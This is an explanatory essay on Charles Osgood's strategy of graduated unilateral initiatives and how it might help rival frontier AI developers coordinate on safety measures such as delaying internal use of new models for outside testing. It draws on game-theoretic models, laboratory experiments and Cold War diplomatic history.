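# Graduated unilateral initiatives as a way to open coordination between AI rivals

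## The mutual-adoption problem and Osgood's proposal

A graduated unilateral initiative is a limited step of restraint or openness that one party to a rivalry takes without waiting for an agreement. The party announces the step, lets the rival verify it, invites the rival to reciprocate, and takes bigger steps only if the rival does. Charles Osgood (1916–1991), a psychologist at the University of Illinois, developed the idea between 1959 and 1962 as a way to wind down the nuclear arms race. He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. Governments have since tried these or similar steps with nuclear tests, biological weapons, short-range warheads and anti-satellite missiles, and rivals reciprocated only some of them. The idea is relevant to AI because some safety measures put rivals in the same position as the nuclear powers in 1959, where each side might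 accept a measure if the other did but waits for the other to go first.

### Two games

Two frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, could each keep their newest model out of their own research for two months while outside testers examine it. If both do this, neither falls behind the other, and both run less risk of losing control of a system they do not understand. If only one does, it falls two months behind, and the danger barely drops because the other company continues as before. The measure therefore has a mutual-adoption requirement, meaning that it yields its benefit only if all the needed parties join.

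People in the industry describe their own position in similar terms. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research. It describes each company and each country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for slower capability gains and warned of a commercially driven race to the bottom. The US Treasury put the argument about rival states more bluntly, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026): "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

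This predicament is usually called a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But the term describes only one of two situations that look alike from outside, and a first concession helps mainly in the other.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe how people who favour racing see it as a prisoner's dilemma, a view they go on to dispute. In this dilemma, each side most prefers to race while the other holds back. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything, is so dangerous even to the winner that each side would rather hold back, provided the other does too. They call this a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call an assurance game or a stag hunt.

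| What happens | Payoff in the assurance game (Katzke and Futerman) | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 3 |
| You race, the rival holds back | 2 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |
| You hold back, the rival races | 0 | 0 |

Only the order of the numbers within each column matters much. (Katzke and Futerman's printed table matches their description only if the column player's payoff comes first; read the other way, holding back would pay whatever the rival did.)

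Let *p* be the probability, as one developer sees it, that its rival will hold back. In the assurance game, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better once *p* passes 1/9, about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to one half. Katzke and Futerman make the general point that the more the parties prefer joint restraint to a joint race, the less confident each has to be that the other will hold back.

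For the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives an expected payoff of 3*p* for holding back and 2 + 2*p* for racing. Holding back would be better only if *p* were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. A developer with these payoffs races even when it is certain that its rival will not.

A concession can therefore tip an assurance game by raising the rival's *p*. A rival that put the chance at 5% and now puts it at 20% has a reason to change course. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the same concession benefits the rival without giving it a reason to cooperate. Over many rounds, the concession can still help by giving cooperation a starting point, but the rival's reason to reciprocate is that it may lose future cooperation if it exploits the concession.

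One complication is that the concession raises the rival's estimate but not the initiator's, so the initiator may be moving while its own *p* is still below the threshold, which is a good reason to keep the step small. Another complication is that cooperative and exploitative types both race as long as each expects the worst. A cooperative type prefers mutual restraint to taking advantage of a restrained rival, and an exploitative type prefers the reverse. The next section covers formal models and laboratory experiments on how a concession might reveal a party's type.

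Researchers disagree about which game AI rivals are playing, partly because they are looking at different things. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gets a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that each power values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any power that pauses alone for safety immediately loses security. If a disaster instead counts for as much as a defeat, the game may no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

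Whether rivals gain from adopting safety together seems to depend largely on the size of the risk. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both cut corners earn 2 each per round and two who both play safe earn 1 each, so without any danger of ruin they have no common interest in safety. Joint safety gives the higher total only when the greatest risk a player can build up by cutting corners exceeds about 13%. Even above that level, cutting corners remains tempting in every round.

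In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously choose their speed while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Both firms are exposed to disaster whenever the leader gets ahead of safety research. Racing is an equilibrium (a pattern from which neither firm gains by departing alone) when the hazard is low or intermediate, and lasting joint pacing is one when the hazard is intermediate or high. In the intermediate range, where both are equilibria, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A first concession would matter most in this range, because at lower hazards the rival has no reason to reciprocate and at higher hazards neither firm needs encouragement. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a lead before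 its rival notices.

### An arms race in reverse

Osgood studied language and meaning, and he approached the arms race as a problem of how each side interpreted the other. He set out his argument at length in "Suggestions for winning the real war with communism" (1959), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. He followed it with a monograph, *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* (1960), and a book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962).

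Osgood started from the fact that nobody had negotiated the arms race. One side built something, the other saw it and built something in return, and the two had coordinated this way for over a decade without a treaty. Like Osgood, the American pacifist Mulford Sibley concluded that if unilateral steps had escalated the arms race, perhaps they could also reverse it. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* reports an October 1961 talk in which Osgood told a student disarmament group that every move in the cold war brought a military reaction and a mirror-image perception on the other side. He found hope in that sensitivity. Early that year the Soviet Union had made a conciliatory gesture over an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane, and President Kennedy had repeated that U-2 spy flights were over. Osgood saw a marked change afterwards in how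 each country's editorials pictured the other.

Editorials are weak evidence, and the analogy has a flaw. A government that ignores a new enemy missile puts itself in danger, but it can safely ignore an enemy's concession and may even benefit from doing so. A concession therefore doesn't create the pressure to respond that a threat does. Many of Osgood's rules make sense as an attempt to supply that pressure while limiting the loss if the attempt fails.

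Osgood's first requirement was that no initiative reduce a country's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one, or leave it unable to meet a conventional attack. He thought the deterrent made a country secure enough to take small risks. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, in an essay in Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), quotes Osgood's conditions of 1959, under which an act should be "clearly disadvantageous to the side making it, yet not cripplingly so". The enemy should be able to see that the act reduced the threat to him, and the act should not increase the threat he posed to the initiator's homeland. Fromm supported the proposal but doubted that anyone could fully meet that last condition, because any reduction in one side's power to attack increases the other's relative power.

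The initiator announces the step in advance to allies, neutrals and the enemy, and says that it is part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. Without an announcement, a rival can attribute the change to a tight budget or an obsolete weapon. The announcement also creates an audience, so the initiator will look foolish if it does not act on the announced day, and others will notice if the rival does not respond.

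The announcement also invites a response. Osgood wanted the rival to have a suitable response available, and wanted the initiator to indicate it clearly so that the rival need not guess what would count. But the initiator must not demand a promise of reciprocation before acting. It carries out the step on schedule whether or not the rival has replied, and continues the series for a considerable time even if relations worsen elsewhere. This persistence matters because a suspicious government would find it hard to distinguish a concession withdrawn after a week of silence from a trick.

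A unilateral step should be as easy for the rival to check as the initiator can make it. When no treaty requires verification, the initiator has to volunteer the proof, a practice called demonstrative verification. A concession involving warheads in a bunker is a poor first step because the rival can't check it, and so is a company's promise about models that only its own staff can see.

Osgood also wanted the steps to vary. His 1962 rules, reprinted in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), call for scientific, cultural, economic, political and legal initiatives as well as military ones, in different places, each unpredictable until announced. Spreading the steps out prevents weakness from concentrating in one place, and surprise presumably gives the other side less time to prepare a dismissal. His examples at Harvard included making the American early-warning system work in both directions,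 to show that the United States had no plan to strike first, and withdrawing from some foreign bases. Fromm's list, taken partly from Osgood, ranged from sharing scientific information to halting nuclear tests.

The strategy is called "graduated" because the risk a party takes grows with its rival's response. The party completes each step it has announced whatever the rival does, but the size of its next step depends on what the rival has done. If our first developer followed Osgood, it would announce the start date of its two-month delay, let the testers publish what they find, and mention two or three things its rival might do in return. If the rival stayed silent, the developer would still complete the two months and then try a different step of about the same modest size. It would not extend the delay to six months until the rival had done something too.

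If the rival exploits the restraint, the initiator resists firmly, but only enough to restore the earlier position, and keeps the invitation to reciprocate open. Osgood added that the intention must be sincere, since allies and enemies would soon find out if it was not. This is sound advice, but outsiders could hardly check whether an initiator was following it.

### Near relations

Osgood's 1960 article had a misleading title, "A Case for Graduated Unilateral Disarmament". Unilateral disarmament usually means that one country dismantles its forces, or at least its nuclear ones, whatever the other does. Under Osgood's scheme, GRIT, a country whose rival never reciprocates keeps nearly everything it started with. Fromm argued for full unilateral disarmament as an ideal, but he conceded that neither superpower would accept it and recommended GRIT as the practical proposal.

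GRIT also differs from tit-for-tat, the strategy for repeated games that Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments made famous around 1980. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. This works well when the two parties have no history. But two tit-for-tat players who have both just defected will keep defecting forever, which is roughly where the superpowers stood in 1959. Osgood's initiator breaks the cycle by cooperating several times in a row. It also accepts responses that differ in kind and size from its own move, whereas tit-for-tat allows only the same move in return. However, the initiator risks losing more. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs in the table, tit-for-tat loses 2 points to a determined exploiter, and only once. Three unanswered concessions at full stakes would lose 6, which is why Osgood wanted the early ones made at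 much lower stakes.

The closest relative is the conditional offer, "we will if you will". If the promise is binding, it has a strong case. Katzke and Futerman point out that in an assurance game a credible conditional commitment, a promise to act that binds only if named others act too, is enough to bring the other player in, and the party that makes it loses nothing if the other refuses. Why would anyone concede first when such a thing exists? Because between rivals it often does not exist. Someone has to make the promise stick and check that the other side has kept its half. Katzke and Futerman themselves doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake, and put more faith in verification. Fromm described the disarmament talks of the 1950s as bargaining in which every concession waited on a guaranteed concession from the Russians, and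 the guarantees were what the two sides could not agree on. A bare conditional offer is also cheap to make, so an exploiter can make it as easily as anyone. (In a laboratory game, Lindskold and Finch (1981) got more cooperation with a note announcing cooperation outright than with one that made it conditional.)

Osgood thought initiatives might get talks moving, and did not mean them to replace negotiation. He compared the process to courtship rather than marriage, with each party watching the other's moves, sometimes leading and sometimes following.

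### Objections

Many specialists thought the whole approach was unsafe. Jerome Wiesner, who soon became Kennedy's science adviser, wrote in his foreword to the same issue of Daedalus that the West did not seem able to halt the arms race safely by unilateral action, and he doubted that Soviet leaders could safely disarm alone either. This is a strong objection to unilateral disarmament but a weaker one to GRIT, because Osgood did not expect unilateral steps to end the arms race by themselves. Fromm argued that each step carried some danger, but that none of it was crippling and all of it was far smaller than the danger of letting the race continue. To the complaint that nobody could trust the Russians, he replied that the policy depended only on their being sane and wanting to survive, not on their morals. In the terms used above, he was betting that the Soviet Union had assurance-game payoffs.

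Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to bring game theory into nuclear strategy, described a different approach in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960). The new thinking on arms control treated deterrence as central to security and looked for ways that enemies could cooperate to improve it, by making retaliatory forces safer from surprise attack and less prone to accident. This might involve no disarmament at all. Osgood also kept the deterrent, so the two were closer than the slogans of the day suggested. But Schelling wanted to remove the temptation to strike first, while Osgood wanted to change what each side believed about the other. Readers who think that weapons and geography drive a rivalry will consider Osgood's aim irrelevant.

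The most thorough critique came from the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz in *Unilateral Initiatives: A Strategy in Search of a Theory* (1965). Horowitz called the position noble and gave unilateral pressure some of the credit for the agreements of 1963 and 1964, but he objected that its supporters had a procedure and no account of why it should work. He argued that disarmament and deterrence were rival theories of what keeps the peace, while unilateral and multilateral steps were merely alternative routes for someone who already believed in disarmament.

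Horowitz thought supporters had hopeful assumptions instead of a theory. They assumed that the American and Soviet systems were converging, though peaceful coexistence might equally intensify the contest. They expected officials under stress to respond rationally, after years in which irrational positions had become entrenched as national policy. Sibley expected the labour movement to support disarmament once leaders adopted it, but workers in the arms industry depended on the arms race for their living, and initiatives might frighten them more than the cold war did. The strategy also assumed that altruism was as strong a motive as self-interest. Horowitz wanted bilateral deals first, on matters such as the spread of nuclear weapons, foreign missile bases and accidental war. Unilateral gestures would become feasible once a climate of negotiation existed.

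Some of these objections are mistaken. GRIT does not depend on altruism or convergence. It could work between two selfish governments that share only a preference for mutual restraint over a mutual race, as long as neither would rather exploit the other. Asking for bilateral agreements first also assumes away the deadlock that Osgood was trying to break. But the objection about domestic interests is serious. In a payoff table, the rival is a single player, while a real rival contains people who gain from the race and can block a response that would suit their country or company as a whole. Horowitz was also right about the missing theory. Osgood could explain how to make a concession legible, but he had much less to say about which opponents would reciprocate, how large a step had to be before anyone believed it, or how long an initiator should persist before concluding that it faced an exploiter.

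Osgood's limited replies to critics lay mostly in the rules themselves. He could point those who feared exploitation to the retained deterrent and the small first steps. He could tell those who preferred talking that words would go on being misunderstood until deeds made them clear. He also showed some irritation, telling the Harvard students that Washington spent far less on thinking up initiatives than on paying "experts" to predict their failure.

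Osgood later tightened the scheme. The nonproliferation researcher Sarah Bidgood notes that a 1980 article of his lists ten criteria and puts much more emphasis than before on protecting the initiator if the other side defects. She also reports an objection from Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of trust between states, that no amount of tightening removes. As reciprocal steps grow, so does the reward for cheating on the next one, and nothing in GRIT itself ensures that a rival who reciprocated honestly when little was at stake will do so when much is.

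## How a concession changes a rival's beliefs: theory and experiments

Horowitz complained in 1965 that unilateral initiatives were a strategy without a theory. The political scientist Andrew Kydd supplied much of that theory in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), which treats a concession as evidence about the party that makes it and works out when a wary rival should find that evidence good enough to act on. Between those dates, psychologists tested Osgood's ideas on students in laboratories, and political scientists searched decades of diplomatic records for signs that rival states respond to each other's conciliatory gestures.

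### The belief a rival needs

Game theorists write *R* for the payoff from mutual restraint, *T* for exploiting a restrained rival, *P* for mutual racing and *S* for being exploited. For a cooperative type, *R* is higher than *T*. The calculation that gave a threshold of 11% in Katzke and Futerman's game works for any such payoffs. With *p* again as the chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is at least as good as racing when

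*p* ≥ (*P* − *S*) / ((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*))

Here *P* − *S* is what the party loses by holding back alone, and *R* − *T* is what it gains by joining a restrained rival instead of exploiting it. With *R* = 4, *T* = 3, *P* = 0 and *S* = −2, the threshold is 2/(1 + 2), or two-thirds. A party with these payoffs wants mutual restraint but is still much harder to persuade to hold back than Katzke and Futerman's players.

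Suppose a government with these payoffs thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is also a cooperative type. That is below two-thirds, so it races. The rival then makes a concession that every cooperative type would make, but only a quarter of exploitative types would. Out of 100 such rivals, all 40 cooperative ones and 15 of the 60 exploitative ones would concede, so a rival that concedes has a 40 in 55 chance, or about 73%, of being cooperative. That is above two-thirds, so the government now has a reason to hold back. If half of exploitative types would make the same concession, the chance would be only 57% and the government would keep racing.

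If the starting belief is 40%, the concession works as long as no more than one in three exploiters would imitate it, but that limit falls to one in eight if the starting belief is 20%.

This reasoning treats the 73% chance that the rival is a cooperative type as the chance that it will show restraint next, which is what the threshold concerns. A cooperative rival may still lose its nerve. If one in ten did, the chance of restraint would drop to about 65%, just below the threshold. Osgood's insistence that the initiator announce a series of steps and keep to it therefore looks sensible, because it makes a cooperative rival more likely to act cooperatively.

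### What the concession has to cost

The example depends on three out of four exploiters declining to concede, even though a concession makes the rival drop its guard. The usual explanation is that the concession is a costly signal, an act that conveys intentions because a party with other intentions would lose too much by performing it. But a high cost alone is not enough to convey intentions.

Suppose that a concession persuades the rival to hold back in the next round, and that without it both sides race and get a payoff of 0. Each side values a payoff in the next round at 0.9 of the same payoff now. A cooperative type expects mutual restraint, which is worth 0.9 × 4, or 3.6. An exploitative type for which *T* is 5 expects to exploit its rival, which is worth 0.9 × 5, or 4.5. The concession distinguishes the cooperative type only if making it would lower the exploitative type's payoff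 now by more than 4.5 and the cooperative type's by less than 3.6. If it would lower both payoffs by 4, the exploitative type makes the concession and the cooperative type does not, the reverse of what a signal of cooperation requires.

A plain payment, such as a donation to a safety institute, therefore can't prove a developer's good faith, because an exploitative competitor would willingly give as much to gain the same trust. A longer relationship shrinks the exploiter's advantage but doesn't remove it, since an exploiter whose payoffs otherwise match those of a sincere developer can cooperate until the last round and then cheat.

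The difference in how much a concession hurts each party has to come from what that party gives up. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains why Kydd thought such a difference would exist. Both types suffer equally if a rival exploits their restraint, but only the exploitative type also gives up a chance to exploit the other side. A government that scraps offensive weapons loses some security whatever its intentions, and if it was planning an attack, it also loses the chance to carry it out. Similarly, a company that lets outside testers publish what they find in a new AI model loses more if it was hoping to hide what the model can do.

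How a rival should read a concession depends partly on the initiator's strength. A party that can barely keep racing gives up little by stopping, even if its intentions are bad, so its rival has reason to discount the gesture. The same concession is better evidence of good intentions when the initiator could plainly have carried on. But a strong initiator can also have so much to spare that a concession doesn't reveal much, as when a country with a thousand surplus missiles retires ten.

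Costs can also fall at different times. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the political scientist Kai Quek's four types of cost. A party bears sunk costs at the outset and installment costs over a period afterwards. It can recover part of a reducible cost later. With tying hands, it incurs a cost only if it breaks its word, as when a leader makes a public promise and would look dishonest for abandoning it.

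Tying hands is attractive in theory. In the example above, an exploiter gains only 1 by cheating a restrained rival instead of cooperating with it, because *T* is 5 and *R* is 4. A penalty of slightly more than 1 for breaking the promise would therefore deter it, whereas an up-front cost would have to exceed 4.5. But the penalty requires somebody to notice the breach and be willing to punish it. A public that dislikes the rival may not mind a broken promise, a difficulty that Patell and Guest raise about American voters. This is one reason to judge Osgood's announcements by their audience.

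### Steps that are too small or too large

Kydd's model has two rounds. In the first, where the stakes are modest, both parties choose at the same time whether to show restraint. Each sees what the other did, revises its belief about the other, and chooses again in the second round, where the main stakes lie. How much the parties learn depends on the stakes of the first round relative to the second, which Yoder and Haynes write as α.

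In their version, a cooperative type gets 2 for mutual restraint and 1 for exploiting its rival, and an exploitative type gets the reverse. Either type gets 0 if both sides race and −1 if it is exploited. Let *t* be each party's initial trust, the probability it assigns to the other being cooperative, and suppose each expects cooperative types to hold back in the first round and exploitative types to race.

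A cooperative party that holds back expects α(2*t* − (1 − *t*)) from the first round and 2*t* from the second. If it races, it expects α*t* from the first round and nothing from the second, because the rival takes it for an exploiter. Holding back is better when α(1 − 2*t*) is below 2*t*. An exploiter that fakes good behaviour expects α(*t* − (1 − *t*)) from the first round and 2*t* from cheating in the second. If it races at once, it expects 2α*t* in total. Faking is better when α is below 2*t*. The table gives both limits on α, as multiples of the main round.

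| Initial trust | Smallest first step that an exploiter would refuse to fake | Largest first step that a cooperative party would risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1.33 | no limit |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | no limit |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 1/5 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 1/10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The rival learns little from a step below the lower limit, because exploiters will take it too, accepting a small loss now for the chance of a bigger gain later. No sensible cooperative party takes a step above the upper limit, though it would be very informative. As trust falls, the right first step gets smaller and the room for error nearly disappears. With 10% trust, a government would have to choose a step worth between a fifth and a quarter of the main prize, and no government could measure the stakes that precisely.

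The lower limit bears on Wheeler's objection that a rival may reciprocate honestly while little is at stake and cheat when more is. A rival may well do so if the next step is many times larger than the current one. Keeping each step a substantial fraction of the next makes faking cooperation a large sacrifice. A graduated series should probably climb slowly, because an exploiter would most like it to start with something tiny and jump to something vital.

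With some payoffs, two parties who really want security can't find suitable signals if they are too mistrustful at first. Kydd claimed in a 2005 book, which Yoder and Haynes quote, that such parties can find them at any level of initial mistrust. This holds for the payoffs in the table, where an exploiter gains no more from a trusting rival than a cooperative party does. But in the earlier example, where the exploiter can gain 5 and the cooperative type 4, the two limits cross when trust falls below about 18%, so any step that an exploiter would refuse is also too risky for a cooperative party. In a 2000 article, Kydd made a narrower claim, that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

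### A test of Kydd's model

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play this game at Purdue University. Over 18 sessions, the students played between 24 and 43 games each, with a new random partner every time, which produced 8,046 observations. The computer told each player their own type and the chance that their partner was cooperative, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. In the second round, two cooperative players earned $1 each if both held back and 33 cents each if both raced, and a player who held back while the other raced earned nothing. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type for a further 50 cents and stated how sure they were.

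Medium stakes did work best. Exploiters became much less willing to make a conciliatory first move as the stakes of the first round grew from 0.2 to 0.4 times those of the second, while cooperative players hardly changed until the stakes were higher. Cooperative players made fewer than 60% of the conciliatory first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. If the two types were about equally common overall, a cooperative player was at most one and a half times as likely as an exploiter to make such a move at the lowest stakes, and between five and six times as likely at the highest. The ratio in the worked example was four. Players also revised their beliefs more after a high-stakes concession than after a low-stakes one, as they should have.

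Cooperation was disappointingly low, however. Pairs of cooperative players had every reason to hold back together, but they did so just over 40% of the time at the best level of stakes. When initial trust was high, their success rate peaked at 54%. When trust was low, they failed 60% to 80% of the time even with stakes in the middle range, although the model implies that at least one of the levels tested in that range should have let them identify each other reliably.

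Much of the failure came from players being more pessimistic than the facts warranted. When holding back in the first round was the rational choice for cooperative players, 43% of them raced, and they earned less as a result. With high trust and a first round worth 0.6 of the second, holding back earned 91 cents on average and racing earned 65. The players who raced against their own interest also gained less trust after a partner's concession, 19 percentage points compared with 25 for those who had cooperated. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators.

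Yoder and Haynes relate this to offensive realism, the school of international relations that holds that states can never know each other's intentions and must assume the worst. They reject it as an account of what rational states must do, since rational players would learn from costly concessions, but they think it may describe how some people behave. For an initiator, this means the same step may persuade one government and leave another unmoved, even when the two have identical interests. It also means Kydd's threshold is best read as a minimum.

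### What announcements add

The Purdue players could not talk to each other, though Osgood thought that talking was essential. Psychologists had already tested this with the prisoner's dilemma. Students usually played many rounds against what they believed was another person, but the experimenters had scripted the opponent's moves.

Svenn Lindskold of Ohio University ran the longest series of these studies. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds each against one of four scripted strategies. The GRIT opponent made a general statement of its intentions, announced its choices and retaliated to some extent when exploited. Another opponent used its announcements to deceive, and a third played tit-for-tat. Both groups and individuals cooperated most with the GRIT opponent. The result for groups is useful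 because states and companies decide through committees, although a small group of students is very different from a cabinet.

Lindskold and Finch tested the effect of an announcement's wording by keeping the opponent's moves the same and changing only a note. Their 48 subjects faced an opponent that cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and every time in the last ten. After round ten, some subjects received an unconditional note saying that the opponent would cooperate because that was how both would earn the most, some received a conditional note offering to cooperate if they did, and some received no note. Either note worked better than none. The unconditional note had its clearest advantage in the last ten rounds, when the opponent cooperated whatever the subject did and was easiest to exploit.

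Costly-signal theory does not fully explain why a handwritten note changed anything, since an exploiter could have written the same words just as easily. Subjects probably used the note to interpret the moves that followed. An unexplained run of cooperation could be carelessness or a trap, but the note made it look like a policy, and every further round in which the opponent kept its word was evidence that the note was true. Talk can also help on its own when both sides would prefer mutual restraint. In a separate laboratory game based on an arms race, messages reduced the choices that lead to racing, even though game theory predicts that players who cannot send messages will always race.

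A subject who moves second can see a concession and take advantage of it with no risk. In one experiment, 96 subjects chose before, after or at the same time as a scripted opponent. The opponent either cooperated half the time in the middle rounds or announced and carried out a conciliatory strategy with some retaliation. The results supported the researchers' prediction that the announced strategy would produce more cooperation in all three orders, including when subjects chose second.

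Another of these studies examined how firmly an initiator should respond when a rival takes advantage. Subjects could fine their opponent, which answered with a smaller, equal or larger penalty, or with none. The opponent then began sending honest promises to cooperate. At first, subjects who had met equal retaliation cooperated more than those who had met a smaller or larger penalty. The difference soon faded, probably because the opponent no longer punished anyone who exploited its promises. Subjects who had met no retaliation were not significantly less responsive to the promises than those who had met an equal penalty. These results modestly support Osgood's rule that an initiator should resist only enough to restore the earlier position.

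The prisoner's dilemma is a crude model of an arms race, and Marc Pilisuk, who had published an early test of Osgood's proposal with Paul Skolnick in 1968, tried to make it more realistic. *Experimenting with the Arms Race* (Pilisuk, 1984) describes a game in which players could ask to inspect each other's weapons before the moves that counted, refuse an inspection, or launch a surprise attack. Some players used inspections to deceive, and some attacked first out of fear when the attack had almost no chance of succeeding. Yet players moved markedly towards disarmament when a scripted opponent either matched their moves or made conciliatory ones.

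Pilisuk's matching strategy was a form of tit-for-tat, so his result does not favour Osgood over Axelrod. Later experiments do not settle the matter either. In a game with 120 subjects and six levels of cooperation, GRIT combined with tit-for-tat was no more effective than GRIT alone. The samples are also small by present standards. Lindskold and Finch had about 16 people for each version of the note, and Lindskold and Collins had about eight groups for each strategy. Samples this small can reveal a large effect, but they give only a rough estimate of its size and are poorly suited to detecting small differences between two strategies that both work.

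Lindskold reviewed the experimental literature in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1978 and judged that it broadly supported Osgood. Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, also considered studies of relations between real states and reached a slightly different conclusion. He recommended reciprocating in general and reserving unilateral initiatives for when both sides are stuck in competition. This reading is more cautious and probably better.

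### Misread moves

In most of these games, both players see exactly what the other did. Real rivals make mistakes and misread each other's actions, and researchers call both kinds of error noise. For example, a local commander might break a ceasefire without orders, or an intelligence agency might mistake a weather balloon for a missile.

Tit-for-tat copes badly with accidental defections. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round. The first then copies that defection, and they keep taking turns defecting until another accident happens. Over a long enough game, they cooperate only about half the time, however rare the accidents are.

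Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod compared three remedies for noise in a 1995 study that became a chapter of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*. A generous player forgives some of its opponent's defections. If both players forgive one defection in ten, a cycle of revenge lasts ten rounds on average instead of continuing indefinitely. A contrite player accepts the punishment for its own accidental defection and doesn't strike back. The third strategy, Pavlov, switches its choice whenever the last round went badly. In computer tournaments, Pavlov was unreliable. Generosity did very well against players that made no allowance for noise, while contrition did better against those that did, because it restored cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation.

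Wu and Axelrod studied mistakes in carrying out a move, where contrition works because the player knows it made one. If the other side misperceives the move instead, neither side knows there was a mistake, because the player believes it kept its word and the other side believes the player cheated. Only generosity or better information helps in that case. An initiator therefore has a practical reason to let its rival inspect as much as possible, since the two may quarrel over whether a concession happened if the rival cannot see it clearly.

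Klapwijk and Van Lange argue in *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in “Noisy” Situations* that generosity may also be useful because giving slightly more than one received communicates trust, which the other party needs when things occasionally go wrong. Osgood's initiator is generous in this sense because it keeps to its announced step even when a week goes badly. But generosity also gives an exploiter more chances, and when the record is noisy, it takes longer to tell an exploiter from a cooperative party that makes mistakes.

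### Rival states in the record

To see whether governments behave like this, Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman used three sets of event data, which list what countries said and did to each other and score each item from very hostile to very friendly. Their *Three-Way Street* (1990) examines relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989.

Their method, vector autoregression, predicts each country's behaviour from its own and the others' earlier behaviour. If American friendliness helps to predict later Soviet friendliness, beyond what past Soviet behaviour predicts, that counts as reciprocity. Goldstein and Freeman found reciprocity among the three and described a gradual improvement in relations, with setbacks. They also examined six cooperative initiatives in detail, from Zhou Enlai's overture at the Bandung conference in April 1955 to Mikhail Gorbachev's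 speech at Vladivostok in July 1986.

*U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (Goldstein and Freeman 1991) describes the behaviour of all three countries as a fairly stable mixture of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine, meaning that governments mostly go on doing what they were doing before. Because of this routine, a sustained initiative can draw a larger response than a single act. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rival's friendliness each month is 0.7 of its own level the month before plus 0.2 of the initiator's. A single friendly act worth 10 raises the rival's friendliness by 2 the next month, and the effect then fades to 1.4 and 1.0. If the initiator repeats the act every month, the response grows from 2 to 3.4 to 4.4 and approaches 6.7. An initiator that gave up after a month would not learn that its rival could respond much more strongly.

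These statistics have three limits. One country's move can come before another's without causing it, because both governments may be reacting to something else, such as a war in a third country or a change of leader. News reports also miss secret messages, where the real exchange may have taken place. And reciprocity includes returning hostility for hostility, so two countries can score high while their relationship is bad.

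Goldstein later showed that reciprocity doesn't guarantee lasting cooperation. Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001), in *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, studied 12 pairs of states and other parties and found reciprocity in nearly all of those in sustained conflict. But reciprocity didn't predict which pairs would become more cooperative over the long run. Either reciprocity or a response to American actions seemed to be necessary for lasting improvement, but neither was sufficient. Enemies can respond in kind to each other for decades and remain enemies, so an initiator still has to make friendly moves for its rival to return.

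Some parties become more hostile when the other side cooperates and give way when it is hostile. *Reciprocity, Bullying, and International Cooperation* (Goldstein and Pevehouse, 1997) calls this bullying, or inverse response, and looks for it in weekly data on the Bosnian war of 1992 to 1995. A series of concessions to a bully makes matters worse, and the pattern can be detected statistically only after many exchanges.

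A government may also prefer an arms race to a mutual halt. Kydd's model excludes this case, because both its cooperative and its exploitative parties prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. By May 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreement on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks failed. Declassified American documents suggest that the US government did not want an agreement at the time. No concession could have secured American agreement through reassurance, because fear of Soviet cheating was not the obstacle.

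### From students to states

The obvious objection to the laboratory work is that the stakes are small, since a student who misjudges a partner loses only 33 cents. Yoder and Haynes defend their sample by noting that most of their players were economics majors at a good university, who could follow the incentives. They also argue that experienced officials should, if anything, behave more rationally, which would strengthen the finding that medium stakes work best and weaken the finding that cooperation falls far short of the theory. That may be right, but they also cite research in which military officers and undergraduates made different choices and handled uncertainty differently. Fear may also distort an official's judgement more when a mistake could end a country's independence.

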